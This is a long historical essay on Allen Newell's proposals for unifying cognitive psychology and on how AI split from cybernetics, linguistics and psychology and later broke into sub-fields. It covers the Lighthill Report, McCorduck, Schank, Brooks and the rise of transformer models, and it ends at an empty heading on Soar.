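The phrase "a genuine slab of human behavior" comes from Newell's second suggestion. He wanted psychologists to build a series of experiments and theories around a single complex task, aiming for a theory sufficient to account for all of it. Psychologists sometimes ran a coordinated series of experiments, as Benton Underwood and his colleagues had on the learning of words, but they usually followed a phenomenon wherever it led. Under his proposal, the task would determine which experiments they needed.

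Newell knew of no example that had fully succeeded, though he offered some partial ones. He thought this was because nobody had really tried the scheme, not because it was too difficult.

One was Klahr's work on child development. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget had found that young children make mistakes when comparing a set with a smaller set inside it. Shown seven red flowers and three white ones, a child may say that there are more red flowers than flowers. In 1970 Klahr and Iain Wallace modelled a task of this type using operations for working out how many things a set contains. Their next paper, in 1972, presented a theory of those operations. Klahr's symposium paper on naming the number of dots at a glance provided new data for that theory. So an experiment that looked like another small study of reaction times filled a gap in the account of the children's task. Newell admitted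 that he had never asked Klahr whether he had planned it that way.

Dansereau's thesis on mental multiplication came closer. The arithmetic in such a problem is easy, but remembering the partial results is hard. To work out 17 × 638 in the usual way, a person multiplies 638 by 7, carrying 5 and then 2, to get 4,466. The person then has to remember that number while multiplying 638 by 10 to get 6,380, and finally add the two to get 10,846.

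The thesis followed an earlier study, *An information processing analysis of mental multiplication* (Dansereau and Gregg, 1966), which counted the steps, such as multiplying, adding, carrying and holding, that each problem would take with pencil and paper. The count correlated highly with the time people needed to solve the problem in their heads. Working aloud rather than silently made no apparent difference, which was reassuring for researchers such as Newell and Simon, who relied on people thinking aloud.

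A count of steps can rank problems by difficulty, but in his thesis Dansereau set out to predict the solution times themselves, using times for single operations that he had measured separately. Newell valued this because it tied the experiments together. If one small study had given a wrong time for moving a number into memory, the predictions for multiplication would also have been wrong, and Dansereau could not have adjusted that time to hide the error.

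The method assumes that an operation takes as long in the middle of a long calculation as it does alone. That may be false, since adding two digits could be slower for someone who is also trying to remember 4,466. If people multiply more slowly than the small studies imply, the theorist learns that the assumption is wrong and that the operations interfere with one another.

Newell's last example, which he called "mostly prospect", was chess. Psychologists already knew that it involves reasoning, search, perception and memory, and Newell expected it also to involve planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning, such as studying books and going over a finished game. He proposed that psychologists try to understand thoroughly how people learn and play chess. He imagined someone asking why it should be chess and answered "Why not?" He thought any task would do if it was complex enough to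 force the studies into close contact with one another.

### One program for many tasks

The third suggestion lets experimenters keep their collection of small tasks, while a theorist builds a single system that performs them all. Newell required this system to take in the instructions for each task as well as carry it out.

If a system did not have to work from the instructions for each task, a theorist could write one set of rules for memory scanning and another for naming the number of dots, put both into one computer and call the result a single program. That would repeat the fault Newell had found in Atkinson and Shiffrin's model of memory. A person who volunteers for an experiment arrives without rules for it, hears a few sentences of instructions and begins. A system that did the same would have to produce its own task model.

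Newell thought his companion chapter and a second chapter by Klahr, which also used a production system, showed roughly how such a project might go, though he called it only a beginning. He also mentioned an alternative, a single program that would take a standard intelligence test such as the Stanford-Binet. One attraction of such a test is that the theorist does not choose the questions. Somebody had called for this in 1964, but Newell saw signs of movement toward it only in work published in 1973 by Earl Hunt and two colleagues.

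Newell had seen work accumulate in AI, where new programs kept appearing that did everything their predecessors had done "and more besides". Psychologists did not usually expect a new theory of memory to reproduce all the results of the old one.

### What a single program leaves open

Davis and King note that any computation can be written as a production system, so calling the mind a production system rules out almost nothing until the theorist specifies the size of the memory, the length of a cycle and how the system chooses among rules. In 1972, Newell and Simon suspected that production systems describe human problem solving so easily because a production system generates it. They admitted they could not prove this, and expected any support to come from many small successes, none of them decisive.

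Newell described an "immense space" of possible control structures, each of which would allow almost any method. He compared finding the right one to working out a computer's machine language without seeing any code, only the results of running programs. He thought that experiments could identify it, but only with a large and varied set of tasks.

The toy model shows why variety helps. The 19-millisecond cycle was a free parameter in the memory task. If the same cycle must also account for naming dots and mental multiplication, its value is already fixed, so the theory can fail on those tasks. But each new task brings a new set of rules, and if the theorist writes those by hand, they are as adjustable as before. Adding tasks therefore tests the shared machinery much more than it tests the rules.

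Theorists can also adjust how a system chooses among rules. Schunn and Klahr, in *Stances*, imagine a reader who hears someone shout "Fire!" The rules for reading and the rules for dealing with the shout now both match, so the system has to choose between them. Early production systems preferred the rule that matched the newest information, or the rule with the most conditions, or simply followed a fixed order. Modellers found that the right order often changed from one task to the next and that neither newness nor the number of conditions predicted the change well. A modeller who rearranges the order for every task is letting the control structure vary again.

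Most production systems of the early 1970s could not learn, so modellers wrote the rules by hand and assumed that some future learning mechanism could have produced them. According to Schunn and Klahr, modellers who built workable learning mechanisms in the 1980s found that those mechanisms could not produce many of the older models' rules. Sometimes turning learning on stopped a model from working at all. This is a strong reason to distrust a hand-written rule set, however well its predicted times match the data, because people could not be using rules they had no way to acquire.

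Analysing one complex task avoids some of these problems but has its own. Chess is a specialised skill that players build up over years, and a theory of it may depend heavily on knowledge that is useful nowhere else. Newell expected the objection that chess poorly represents many important mental activities. He replied that "no task is universal", and that psychologists could leave completeness for later. For now, he thought, they should work a couple of levels above the scattered tasks of the day.

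That is a fair answer to anyone who wants the first slab to contain everything. It is a weaker answer to the worry that a group studying chess and a group studying reading might each build a detailed, successful theory with different memories and control structures, which would leave psychology with the same trouble on a larger scale. Newell's rule about knowing the subject's method is also harder to follow in chess, because people have far more methods to choose from than in Sternberg's task. Of Newell's suggestions, only the single program requires different tasks to share the same machinery. He pursued it with Soar until he died in 1992, the year he had named in his forecast for psychology.

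## How AI separated from cybernetics, linguistics and psychology, 1955 to 1980

In his 1973 commentary, Newell exempted AI, his other field, from the complaint. He felt that it had "the ingredients of accumulation", although its critics kept insisting that progress was impossible in principle. Robots were doing much better than before. Terry Winograd of MIT had written a program that conversed in English about blocks on an imaginary table top, and Newell thought it a real advance on earlier attempts to make computers handle language.

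Newell gave the claim a single paragraph. He returned to AI's development in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* (Newell, 1982), which he wrote because graduate students had asked for some history. It appeared in a book in 1983. In it, he recalls his twenty-questions commentary, says binary oppositions have fascinated him ever since, and tells the history of AI through a list of them.

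Newell gave two reasons for this unusual plan. Historians of science usually work backwards from the ideas that succeeded, and he thought it was too early to know which ideas those were. He also could not organise the story around theories, because AI's theories mostly existed as programs. He warned that his dates were rough, and that he had taken part in these events and was still a partisan in some of the disputes.

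The list has 36 entries. Six disputes are older than AI, and the other thirty began between 1955 and 1980, with about fifteen active at any one time. Beside each entry Newell noted its main consequence, which is often that one field parted from another. These are some of them:

| Opposition | Newell's dates | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic versus continuous systems | from 1955 | Split AI from cybernetics |
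| Problem-solving versus recognition | 1955–65 | Split AI from pattern recognition |
| Psychology versus neurophysiology | 1955–65 | Split AI from cybernetics |
| Performance versus learning | 1955–65 | Split AI from pattern recognition |
| Competence versus performance | from 1965 | Split linguistics from AI and psychology |
| Memory versus processing | 1965–75 | Split cognitive psychology from AI |
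| Power versus generality | 1965–75 | Changed which tasks AI studied |
| Language versus tasks | 1970–80 | Made natural language central |
| Toy versus real tasks | from 1975 | Moved AI towards applications |

### Cybernetics and pattern recognition

Cybernetics is the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. A thermostat, for example, measures the gap between the actual and the desired temperature and acts to close it. In 1943 the mathematician Norbert Wiener and two colleagues argued that a machine with feedback could have a purpose, and the field grew quickly over the next decade. Pattern recognition, the attempt to build machines that identify letters, spoken words or pictures, was closely tied to cybernetics.

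Newell recalls that until the early 1960s, everyone trying to explain mental abilities by mechanisms knew each other's work and went to the same conferences. He describes this as "one big, somewhat chaotic, scientific happening", in which people disagreed about four things.

Some AI researchers based their theories on systems that use continuous quantities, such as the strengths of connections in a network, and others on programs that manipulate symbols. They also disagreed about whether a machine should first learn to recognise things or to solve problems, and whether its designers should take ideas from the brain or from psychology. Some built systems that learned, while others built systems that performed a difficult task from the start.

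The Perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed at Cornell in the late 1950s, fell on one side of all four questions. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) describes the hardware version, which had 400 photoelectric cells connected to artificial neurons. Adjustable resistors stored the strengths of the connections, and electric motors turned them as the machine learned to recognise images. Newell and Simon's Logic Theorist fell on the other side, since it worked with symbols and solved problems in a humanlike way without first having to learn how.

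Four independent disputes allow sixteen combinations of views, and many of these combinations had supporters, as Newell remembers it. Cybernetics favoured continuous systems and looked to the brain, but had no firm position on the other two disputes. By 1965 most researchers fell into one of two camps, and anyone who knew a person's view on one question could guess their views on the other three.

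Newell thought that the choice between programs and networks of continuous signals came first and led to the other divisions in AI. Programs suit puzzles and proofs, and because people can describe how they solve these, the people who wrote the programs turned to psychology. Networks suit recognition and resemble the nervous system. He also thought that theories built from different kinds of system are almost impossible to compare, and that scientists' hunches about what matters depend on the kind they use. The two groups therefore had less and less to discuss.

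The two camps also ended up in different departments, the continuous camp in electrical engineering and the symbolic camp in the new departments of computer science. Newell thought, though, that "by almost any account" AI and pattern recognition should be one field. He dated the separation to about 1965 but knew of no event that marked it. The clearest sign he cited came in 1971, after the fields had already separated, when the second International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, in London, decided that the conference would no longer accept papers purely on pattern recognition.

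Citation data broadly support his dates. Cardon and colleagues compared citations to two large sets of papers, one on symbolic AI and one on neural networks. They found that symbolic work gained ground from the early 1960s and dominated from the middle of the decade until the early 1990s. They collected the neural-network papers with search terms such as "perceptron" and "neural network", so the comparison does not cover the many pattern-recognition researchers who used other statistical methods.

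They also describe causes that Newell leaves out of his account of the split. One is money. Between 1964 and 1974, MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75 percent of the AI funding from the US Air Force and ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. Another is *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book in which Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved that simple networks could not do certain things. In the best-known example, an artificial neuron has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should fire when exactly one of them is 1. The neuron multiplies the inputs by weights *a* and *b*, adds the results and fires if the total is above a threshold *t*.

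- With both inputs at 0 the total is 0 and the neuron must stay silent, so *t* cannot be negative.
- With only one input at 1 it must fire, so *a* > *t* and *b* > *t*.
- With both at 1 the total is *a* + *b*, which is more than 2*t* and therefore more than *t*. The neuron fires when it should not.

No choice of weights avoids this, though a network with another layer of neurons in between can do the task. Cardon and colleagues regard the book as an excommunication, after which neural networks lost their funding. If Newell's dates are right, the camps had separated four years earlier, so the book could only have made it harder for one of them to continue.

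John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955, partly to escape association with cybernetics. In a book review reproduced in *John McCarthy and the 'AI' schism from 'cybernetics'* (2024), he explains that he wanted to avoid having either to accept Wiener as a guru or to argue with him. According to *Conjoined Twins*, a history column in *Communications of the ACM*, AI's leaders drew firm boundaries in the 1960s that kept out topics and approaches from cybernetics. Newell was one of those leaders, and his account of four disputes sorting people into camps makes the process sound more spontaneous than it probably was.

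### Linguistics

Linguistics was already an established discipline with roots in the humanities, and few linguists had joined the common meetings. In 1965 Noam Chomsky, a linguist at MIT, made the distinction between *competence* and *performance* central to linguistics, which fixed the field's relation to AI. Competence is what speakers know about their language, above all its grammar. Performance is what they say, which also depends on their memory, mood and tiredness. For example, a tired speaker may lose track of a sentence halfway through but still know the grammar.

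Chomsky's followers gave competence absolute priority over performance, and Newell wrote that "a more effective field-splitter would be hard to find." AI, cognitive psychology and the study of how people produce and understand sentences all dealt with performance, so nothing discovered in those fields could change linguistic theory. Ideas flowed out of linguistics, especially into psychology, but hardly any flowed back.

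In the late 1960s Ross Quillian and others in AI also objected to Chomsky's theory. It had separate components for syntax, the structure of sentences, and semantics, their meaning, which suggested that a listener works out the structure first. Quillian and the others argued that listeners do not keep the two apart. In "The boy hit the man with the hat", grammar alone does not settle whether the man has the hat or the boy hit him with it, but most people know that boys seldom use hats as weapons. AI researchers began to study language on their own, and Newell could find only one mainstream linguist among the contributors to their first regular conference in 1975.

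### Psychology

Between 1955 and 1965, AI influenced psychology mainly through work on problem solving and on how people form concepts. Psychologists then turned to memory. Research on short-term memory and the brief visual store that precedes it gave them an exciting picture of the mind as a set of connected boxes, and experiments like Sternberg's showed how to time mental processes. Newell says Ulric Neisser's 1967 textbook *Cognitive Psychology* marked the change.

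AI researchers at the time had little interest in the boxes. EPAM, Simon and Feigenbaum's program that modelled how people memorise, became part of psychology and dropped out of AI. Both fields studied long-term memory, but this did not bring them together at first. AI researchers wanted to represent general knowledge, such as the fact that canaries are birds, while psychologists tested whether people remembered seeing the word "canary" on a list. Newell dates the first serious contact to *Human Associative Memory*, a 1973 book by John Anderson and Gordon Bower.

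Newell describes the split as a difference of level, with AI studying programs and psychology studying the machinery that runs them. His 1973 complaint that psychologists had no theory of control fits this division. Psychologists were studying memory, and the people who knew most about sequencing operations were writing AI programs.

### Divisions inside AI

Early AI programs each did one hard thing, such as proving theorems or playing checkers. Newell calls this *power*. None had the common sense of a small child, and in the mid-1960s many researchers turned to *generality*. To understand everyday reasoning, they gave their programs small made-up problems, such as how a monkey can reach some bananas. This movement had ended by 1975, though work on powerful programs had never stopped. The best chess programs of the time examined about a million positions for each move.

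Part of the movement towards common sense became its own field. Researchers found that a program needed a surprising amount of knowledge and inference to understand even a very simple story, and concluded that they could study intelligence through language alone. Their programs only had to understand what they were told. This separated the field from the rest of AI, where researchers had always given programs tasks whose difficulty they could judge.

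Other researchers came to think that intelligence depends less on clever search than on large amounts of specific knowledge. They built expert systems, programs that hold much of what a specialist knows about one subject. DENDRAL worked out the structure of molecules from measurements of their fragments, and MYCIN advised doctors on which drugs to use against infections. These researchers began to call the small problems "toy" tasks and said AI should outgrow them.

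Funders agreed, and during the 1970s ARPA, by then renamed DARPA, pressed AI researchers to produce something useful. The climate in Washington was poor for basic research. Newell points out that "toy versus real" mixed up the question of whether to do basic or applied research with the question of whether artificial puzzles were any good for basic research. Someone with no interest in applications could still prefer to study medical diagnosis because it certainly takes intelligence.

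Throughout the period, AI was also divided, though less openly, between people who wanted to imitate human thinking and people who wanted to analyse each task as engineers and solve it in whatever way worked. Newell saw hardly anyone change sides. Researchers stayed in their niches, with only a superficial understanding of how the others worked. Pamela McCorduck similarly described researchers in different sub-fields as barely speaking to one another.

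### Lighthill's forecast

While American researchers were dividing AI by topic, James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician from outside the field, proposed dividing it by purpose. The Science Research Council, which funded university science in Britain, had asked him for an independent view. He spent two months reading and consulting researchers, and the Council published his survey with several replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, 1973).

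Lighthill sorted AI work into three categories. Category A, advanced automation, used computers to replace people at particular jobs, such as reading handwriting or translating. Category C used computers to model the nervous system and so belonged with psychology and neurobiology. Category B, which he called both "bridge" and "building robots", lay between them and covered machines that imitated human abilities without doing a useful job, including chess programs and Winograd's program. He thought that A and C had little in common, that the unity of AI therefore depended on B, and that B was failing.

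Lighthill's main reason was the *combinatorial explosion*, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. A program with ten choices at each step faces a million sequences after six steps and a trillion after twelve. He concluded that only programs with a great deal of human knowledge about one subject succeeded, and that general programs were as remote as ever. He predicted "fission" within 25 years, with work in A joining the industries that used it, work in C joining the life sciences, and B losing its prestige and then its funding.

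Lighthill warmly praised Winograd's program, Newell's example of accumulation, but thought that it mattered mostly to the psychology of language and that its methods would fail in a world wider than a table of blocks. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, replied that Winograd had brought together ten years of work by others, including two programming languages and a way of handling grammar. If Sutherland was right, Newell had picked a good example. Sutherland also argued that Lighthill's category B should stand for basic research, with its own aim of finding general principles of intelligent behaviour, and that categories A and C got most of their new ideas from it.

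Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, sided with Lighthill and called "artificial intelligence" a pernicious label for a mixed bunch of activities. He doubted that AI had originated everything its supporters credited to it. Sutherland had presented the need to analyse grammar and meaning together as a recent insight, but Needham had met the idea sixteen years earlier in work on language and computers, and it was not new then. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, at Edinburgh, valued AI chiefly for what it could reveal about human thought. He proposed grouping the relevant sciences as "cognitive science", with mathematical, linguistic, psychological and physiological branches.

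In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, McCarthy objected that the survey's three categories left out AI's main business, the study of information and problem solving, whether by a person, an animal or a machine. But he was harder on his own field than Newell had been. He complained of a "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone gets a computer to do something new and reports that it worked without explaining how, which makes it hard for later work to build on the result. He thought nobody had written a comprehensive review of AI because the field was confused about its achievements and issues. Overall, he estimated that AI progressed faster than most social sciences and more slowly than many physical ones.

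Lighthill's predictions were partly right. Expert systems did well by concentrating on one subject, as he had expected of category A, and by the mid-1970s David Marr was linking computer vision to neuroscience. But Marr's successors worked inside AI, and basic research continued in the United States. In Britain, the report itself reduced confidence in AI for almost a decade, so the decline of category B there is weak evidence that he had judged it correctly.

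### Old disputes and new programs

Six of the oppositions on Newell's list recur at least once, and serial versus parallel processing appears three times. In 1973 he had criticised psychology because its oppositions never seemed to be settled. In 1982 he argued that neither the return of an issue nor its disappearance shows whether a field is making progress. He judged progress by theories, data and techniques instead, and concluded that the first 25 years of AI were a story of "accumulation and assimilation, not one of shift and abandonment".

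Newell can hold both views because his complaint in 1973 was that psychologists used oppositions in place of theories. In AI the programs contained the theory, and he thought the issues served mainly to motivate people, since they were exciting enough to prompt action but too vague to interfere with the work. He also suspected that researchers often choose an approach first and then look for reasons to prefer it, so that their rationalisation turns into analysis.

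A list of disputes cannot show that the programs built on one another, however, and Newell admitted that this would take a different kind of history. His own account describes one clear case where they did not. Until the late 1970s, anyone who wanted to build a program that learned had to decide what range of programs it could turn itself into, and how it would move from one to another. Everyone decided differently, and Newell judged that the results did not add up to a coherent effort. Production systems changed this because they can learn by adding a rule. Researchers who adopted them made the same first choice, and their learning programs had much in common. Newell noted the risk that if production systems were the wrong choice, all of these researchers would have made the same mistake.

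The phrase "not one of shift and abandonment" also describes only the researchers who kept the name AI. Neural network research had lost its funding, and those who continued it worked outside that group. In his last entries, dated 1980, Newell noted new networks of millions of simple parallel elements and expected them to become a substantial sub-field again, "this time within AI". Cardon and colleagues find that work on neural networks overtook symbolic work in the mid-1990s, and most of what people now call AI comes from it.

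## McCorduck's account of AI breaking into sub-fields

Newell told the history of AI through its disputes, many of which split researchers into separate groups. In the enlarged edition of *Machines Who Think*, McCorduck (2004, p. 424) described the result as "the rough shattering of AI in subfields". Most readers know the phrase only from other writers, who quote it with some of the surrounding words cut. As quoted, her examples are vision, natural language, decision theory, genetic algorithms and robotics. Each had sub-sub-fields of its own, and she thought researchers in different ones would have hardly anything to say to each other.

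### When it happened

McCorduck was almost certainly using the phrase to describe the 1980s and 1990s rather than AI's early years, because page 424 is in a 30,000-word afterword that summarises the field since the first edition of 1979. Shortly before it, she discusses an early-1980s argument between "neats", who wanted to build AI on a single formal system such as logic, and "scruffies", who combined whatever worked and kept adjusting a program until it behaved.

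Two of her examples, genetic algorithms and decision theory, also fit no earlier date. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate answers to a problem, copies the better ones with random changes and mixtures, and repeats this over many generations. John Holland set out the theory in a 1975 book, and the first international conference on the subject took place in 1985. Decision theory is the mathematics of choosing an action based on how good and how likely its possible outcomes are. It requires probabilities, which the founders of AI mostly did without. Mackworth (2005), in *The Coevolution of AI and AAAI*, recalls that the young field attacked and excluded rivals such as pattern recognition, neural networks and "even probability theory".

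The first edition of McCorduck's *Machines Who Think* tells a single story, and the topics that later became sub-fields appear as chapters in it. It begins with ancient legends of artificial beings and turns at the Dartmouth conference of 1956, which she calls a rite of tribal identification. Robots share a chapter with the search for general intelligence. In the next chapter, McCorduck covers programs that understand language and programs that interpret pictures, and presents their problems as parallel. The last chapter returns to the claim that united the field, that a physical system can think by working with symbols. McCorduck thought this idea might do for the study of the mind what evolution had done for biology.

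Some of this unity came from her sources, since she had interviewed the founders. She presents the Perceptron and other attempts to copy the brain mainly as early failures. AI could still look like a single field from Pittsburgh, even though it had already separated from cybernetics and pattern recognition. Newell (1983) thought hers was one of the few histories of AI to go beyond prefaces and acknowledgements, though he noted that it did not claim to follow formal historical method.

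In her 2019 memoir, McCorduck recalls a dinner during AI's international conference in Boston in 1977, where Newell asked whether she believed in the "two cultures", the novelist C. P. Snow's idea that scientists and literary people cannot understand each other. Newell thought there were more like seventy-five cultures, none of them able to talk sensibly to the others. He was speaking of all fields of learning, but she later made much the same complaint about the sub-fields of AI.

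Conference dates give a rough check on the period. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, formerly the American Association for Artificial Intelligence) lists the specialist meetings it has sponsored, several of which have numbered editions.

| Conference | Edition in 2004 | First meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning (ICML) | 21st | 1980 |
| Uncertainty in AI (UAI) | 20th | 1985 |
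| Knowledge representation and reasoning (KR) | 9th | 1989 |
| Knowledge discovery and data mining (KDD) | 10th | 1995 |

UAI and KDD have met every year, so their starting dates can be worked out from their edition numbers alone, but ICML, which began as a workshop at Carnegie Mellon, and KR skipped some years. The main conferences on computer vision, robotics and neural networks began in 1983, 1984 and 1987 respectively.

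AAAI had helped to start international conferences, and their success drew several key areas away from its own national conference, where the specialists used to meet each other. A new conference does not prove that its founders had stopped talking to everyone else, since a growing field needs more meetings anyway. When Barbara Grosz was AAAI's president, from 1993 to 1995, the commercial boom of the 1980s was over and researchers feared a long "winter" of low funding. Grosz (2005) recalls in *Whither AI* that the main challenge was to chart a path that the broadest range of AI researchers would endorse.

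Citations are a less direct measure of the split. In 2019 Morgan Frank and three colleagues traced the references in AI papers back to 1950. Early papers drew strongly on philosophy, among other fields, while modern ones mostly cite mathematics and computer science. Social scientists cite AI less than its growth would suggest, and Frank and his colleagues suspected that the move from journals to topic-specific conferences had made the work harder for outsiders to follow. Their results measure AI's distance from other disciplines, so they would not show whether vision researchers read work on language.

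### Was the field ever whole?

Several people who regretted the break remembered AI as unified in the early 1980s. In December 2004 Bill Havens, who ran the Intelligent Systems Lab at Simon Fraser University in Canada, told the writer of *AI Revisited*, a column on the Japanese technology site gihyo.jp, that AI "has splintered into various isolated sub-fields". He said that researchers had shared assumptions and a methodology twenty years before, but that now the vision people had nothing to say to the language people, or to people like him who worked on scheduling. In *(AA)AI More than the Sum of Its Parts*, Ronald Brachman (2006), another president of AAAI, cites the common view that AI had been a unified field 25 years earlier and had since become a loose set of specialties.

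Roger Schank of Yale, who had named the neats and scruffies, was writing during the period Havens remembered so fondly. His 1983 essay, *The Current State Of AI*, described a field that was in serious disruption and had always been somewhat fragmented. In his account, the fragments were laboratories. Each kept its own best students, so one laboratory's theories and programs often had little to do with another's, and the laboratories did not even agree on which topics mattered. Conference committees were rejecting large numbers of papers as junk, yet nobody could state what would count as an advance.

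If Schank was right, Newell's claim that AI was cumulative needs qualifying. A new program could do everything its predecessor did "and more besides", as Newell put it, and still have no influence outside the laboratory that produced them both. Havens, two decades later, describes isolated topics instead of isolated laboratories. This was progress in one respect, because people who worked on the same topic in different cities could now meet at the same conference and compare results. But they had less reason to talk to colleagues down the corridor who worked on other topics.

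Mackworth's recollection also makes the old unity look less attractive, because some of it had come from keeping people out. He thought AI, now established, could do without such "ideological purity" and concentrate on problems instead of defending favourite tools.

### Pieces that nobody joined

Schank worried mainly that researchers kept building small parts of systems. He asked how many parsers (programs that work out the grammar of a sentence), edge detectors (programs that find outlines in a picture) and theorem provers the field would need before people saw that any real mental task uses such programs together. He argued that building the parts one at a time would not work, because each part affects the others. A researcher might spend years on a part and then find that the system above it had made it unnecessary.

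He also complained about work that applied an existing technique to one more case, such as a parser for another language or an expert system for making paint. It reminded him of his student days in linguistics, when someone could earn a doctorate by writing a Chomsky-style grammar for another language, preferably an obscure one. Newell had similarly complained that a new phenomenon could keep an experimental psychologist busy without changing any general theory.

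Schank's first remedy, which resembled Newell's slab, was for researchers to build integrated systems that attempted the whole of a real task, such as recognising faces or translating. He also insisted that programs must learn. Yale's story-understanding programs could read the same story three times in a row without getting bored or even noticing the repetition, which Schank thought destroyed their credibility as intelligent systems. He proposed defining AI as the science of programs that improve themselves through experience, and admitted that this would disqualify most people in the field.

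Rodney Brooks, who built robots at MIT, doubted that AI's sub-fields would ever fit together. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical look at Brooks's 1991 paper of the same name, quotes his complaint that AI had made "a retreat into specialized subproblems". He wrote that some of its dreamers still felt the pieces would one day fit together. Brooks thought human intelligence was too complex and too little understood for anyone to divide it into the right pieces yet.

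Brooks illustrated this with a story in which engineers from the 1890s travel to the 1980s and spend a few hours in the cabin of a Boeing 747. They return home knowing that flight is possible and start work on the reclining seats and double-glazed windows they saw. Their work may be excellent, but it will not enable anyone to fly, because they have divided the problem by what a passenger notices. Brooks suspected that "vision", "language" and "reasoning" were divisions of this kind. He preferred to start with complete robots that had very simple abilities and reacted directly to their sensors, then add abilities one at a time while the robots kept working in the real world.

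Brachman was just as worried about the field but took the opposite view of the pieces, arguing that intelligence comes from the interaction of many components, none of which is intelligent alone. Suppose someone asks a robot for the cup behind the kettle. Its language program needs information about what is on the table to work out which cup is meant, and its vision program needs the sentence to work out where to look. Specialists in language and vision can each leave the other's part to a colleague, so nobody studies how the two work together. Brachman proposed large projects and shared "grand challenges" that would force researchers to integrate their systems. Daniel Bobrow, who had been president of AAAI around 1990, agreed. Bobrow (2005), in *AAAI*, wrote that the field's most important challenge was to make components built by different methods work together in larger systems.

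Brachman and Bobrow disagreed with Brooks about the value of the specialists' work, and argument alone could not settle the question. Brachman and Bobrow's view implied that the specialists had been making usable parts, which the field needed engineers to assemble, while Brooks's implied that much of the work would have to be thrown away.

### The case for specialising

Havens, who described the splintering most bluntly, was also a good example of what it had made possible. His sub-field, constraint programming, deals with schedules. Suppose an office has to fit 20 meetings into a week with 10 free slots. Each meeting can go in any slot, so there are 10²⁰ possible timetables, and a computer checking a billion a second would need more than 3,000 years to check them all. This is the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill thought would defeat general programs.

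A constraint program avoids most of the checking. Suppose Ann must attend the first and second meetings. When the program puts the first on Monday morning, it removes Monday morning from the options for the second, which rules out 10¹⁸ timetables without checking any of them. It does the same after every choice, and when a meeting has no slot left, it goes back and changes an earlier choice. Havens's company was using such methods to schedule a group of imaging satellites, and had come second in the bidding to schedule the National Football League's 256 games across four television networks. None of this required a theory of vision or language. Havens was not trying to explain human thought either, and remarked that people are very bad at doing such scheduling in their heads.

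Other specialists had similar successes, though the public seldom credited AI with them. William Cohen at Carnegie Mellon trained programs to find websites that contained shopping catalogues. They gave each word a weight and adjusted the weights, using sites that people had already labelled, until sites with a catalogue scored high and the rest scored low. Adding up weighted evidence is essentially what the Perceptron did, so AI was again using a method it had pushed out in the 1960s. In 2004, McCorduck pointed to the programs that credit card companies had used for two decades to spot unusual purchases. She also noticed that AI researchers had often dropped a good idea because their machines were too weak, and that a later generation had then rediscovered it. This pattern is less flattering to AI than Newell's "accumulation and assimilation".

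Specialists also found it easier to agree on a test. Adam Jacoff's group at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology built an obstacle course of stairs, fallen walls and rubble for search-and-rescue robots, and had copies set up in several places, including Tokyo, so that teams could compare their robots on the same course. Jacoff advised anyone who thought they had made a breakthrough to run their robot through it 50 times. In image labelling, researchers competed on a shared collection of pictures. Error rates fell from 28 percent in 2010 to under 3 percent in 2016, according to McCorduck's 2019 memoir, while people get about 5 percent wrong.

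AI also became more mathematically rigorous. McCorduck wrote in 2004 that it was enjoying a "Neat hegemony" of people who thought machine intelligence was best expressed in logical or mathematical terms. The sub-fields may have had little contact with each other, but more of them were using statistics and optimisation, which later made it easier to transfer methods between them.

However, the programs that excelled at narrow tests in the 2010s, in games for example, tended to falter if anyone changed the task even slightly. Some shared tests did reward integration. In March 2004 DARPA held a desert race for driverless vehicles, and the best of them, from Carnegie Mellon, stopped after about seven miles. In the next race, in 2005, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. To finish, a vehicle had to see, plan and steer at the same time, so teams had to combine these abilities, much as Brachman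 wanted.

### One kind of model, many communities

Readers of McCorduck's 2004 edition asked whether general-purpose machines as intelligent as people existed. She replied "Not yet", adding that scientists were trying to design one, even if it meant giving up some specialised ability.

The largest step came from translation, a specialty within AI, when Google researchers introduced a type of neural network called the transformer in 2017. It takes in a sequence of items, each represented by a list of numbers, and updates each list using information from the others. The items can be words, pieces of computer code or parts of an image. For example, a program can cut a picture 224 pixels square into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turn each patch into a list of numbers. Researchers train the network on enormous quantities of such material, typically to predict the next item, and the same design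 learns to handle all of it. By 2026 a single general-purpose model could hold a conversation, interpret a photograph and write working software.

Developers did not build large language models by connecting the sub-fields' programs, and these models can answer questions without a separately written parser. Schank had warned that a larger system might make a part unnecessary, and this outcome is strong evidence for Brooks's doubt that the field had found the right pieces. It is weaker evidence for Brooks's own programme, because the new models began with text and his robots began with sensors and legs. The specialists' work was not wasted, since they supplied the transformer and the shared tests on which neural networks first proved effective.

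Schank had also asked for a single theory of prediction and error that would let a program forecast the weather, play chess or coach a football team. General-purpose models come far closer to this than anything his contemporaries built. But he imagined a program that would find and correct the faulty rule behind a mistake. A neural network spreads what it has learned over billions of numbers, so there is usually no single rule to find.

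The communities have changed less than the methods. All four conferences in the table still meet, and vision and language researchers still have their own conferences, though many of them now study the same models. AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025) describes how AAAI's president, Francesca Rossi, convened a panel of 24 experienced researchers to assess where the field was going. The panel divided the field into 17 topics. A list of topics doesn't prove that sub-fields are isolated, and one panel was responsible for all of these. Still, researchers can share a tool with every other sub-field and continue to work on questions specific to their own.

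McCorduck published her last account in 2019, when this convergence had begun but few people outside the field had noticed it. She reported the prediction of Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, that its game-playing programs would lead to general instead of specialised AI, and commented only "Maybe." She wrote that models of the complete range of human cognition were "not yet at hand", partly because filling in the details demands so much of the people who build them. Her friend Edward Feigenbaum thought that a grand theory of the mind might never come, because evolution had put human intelligence together from whatever was available.

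The general-purpose models do not by themselves overturn McCorduck's verdict, because she wanted an explanation of how people think, and a machine can do the same things in a different way. Experimenters have only recently begun to test whether a language model can also serve as a model of people. McCorduck's own example of a grand model was Soar, which Newell left unfinished when he died.

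## Soar, Newell's own unified theory of cognition

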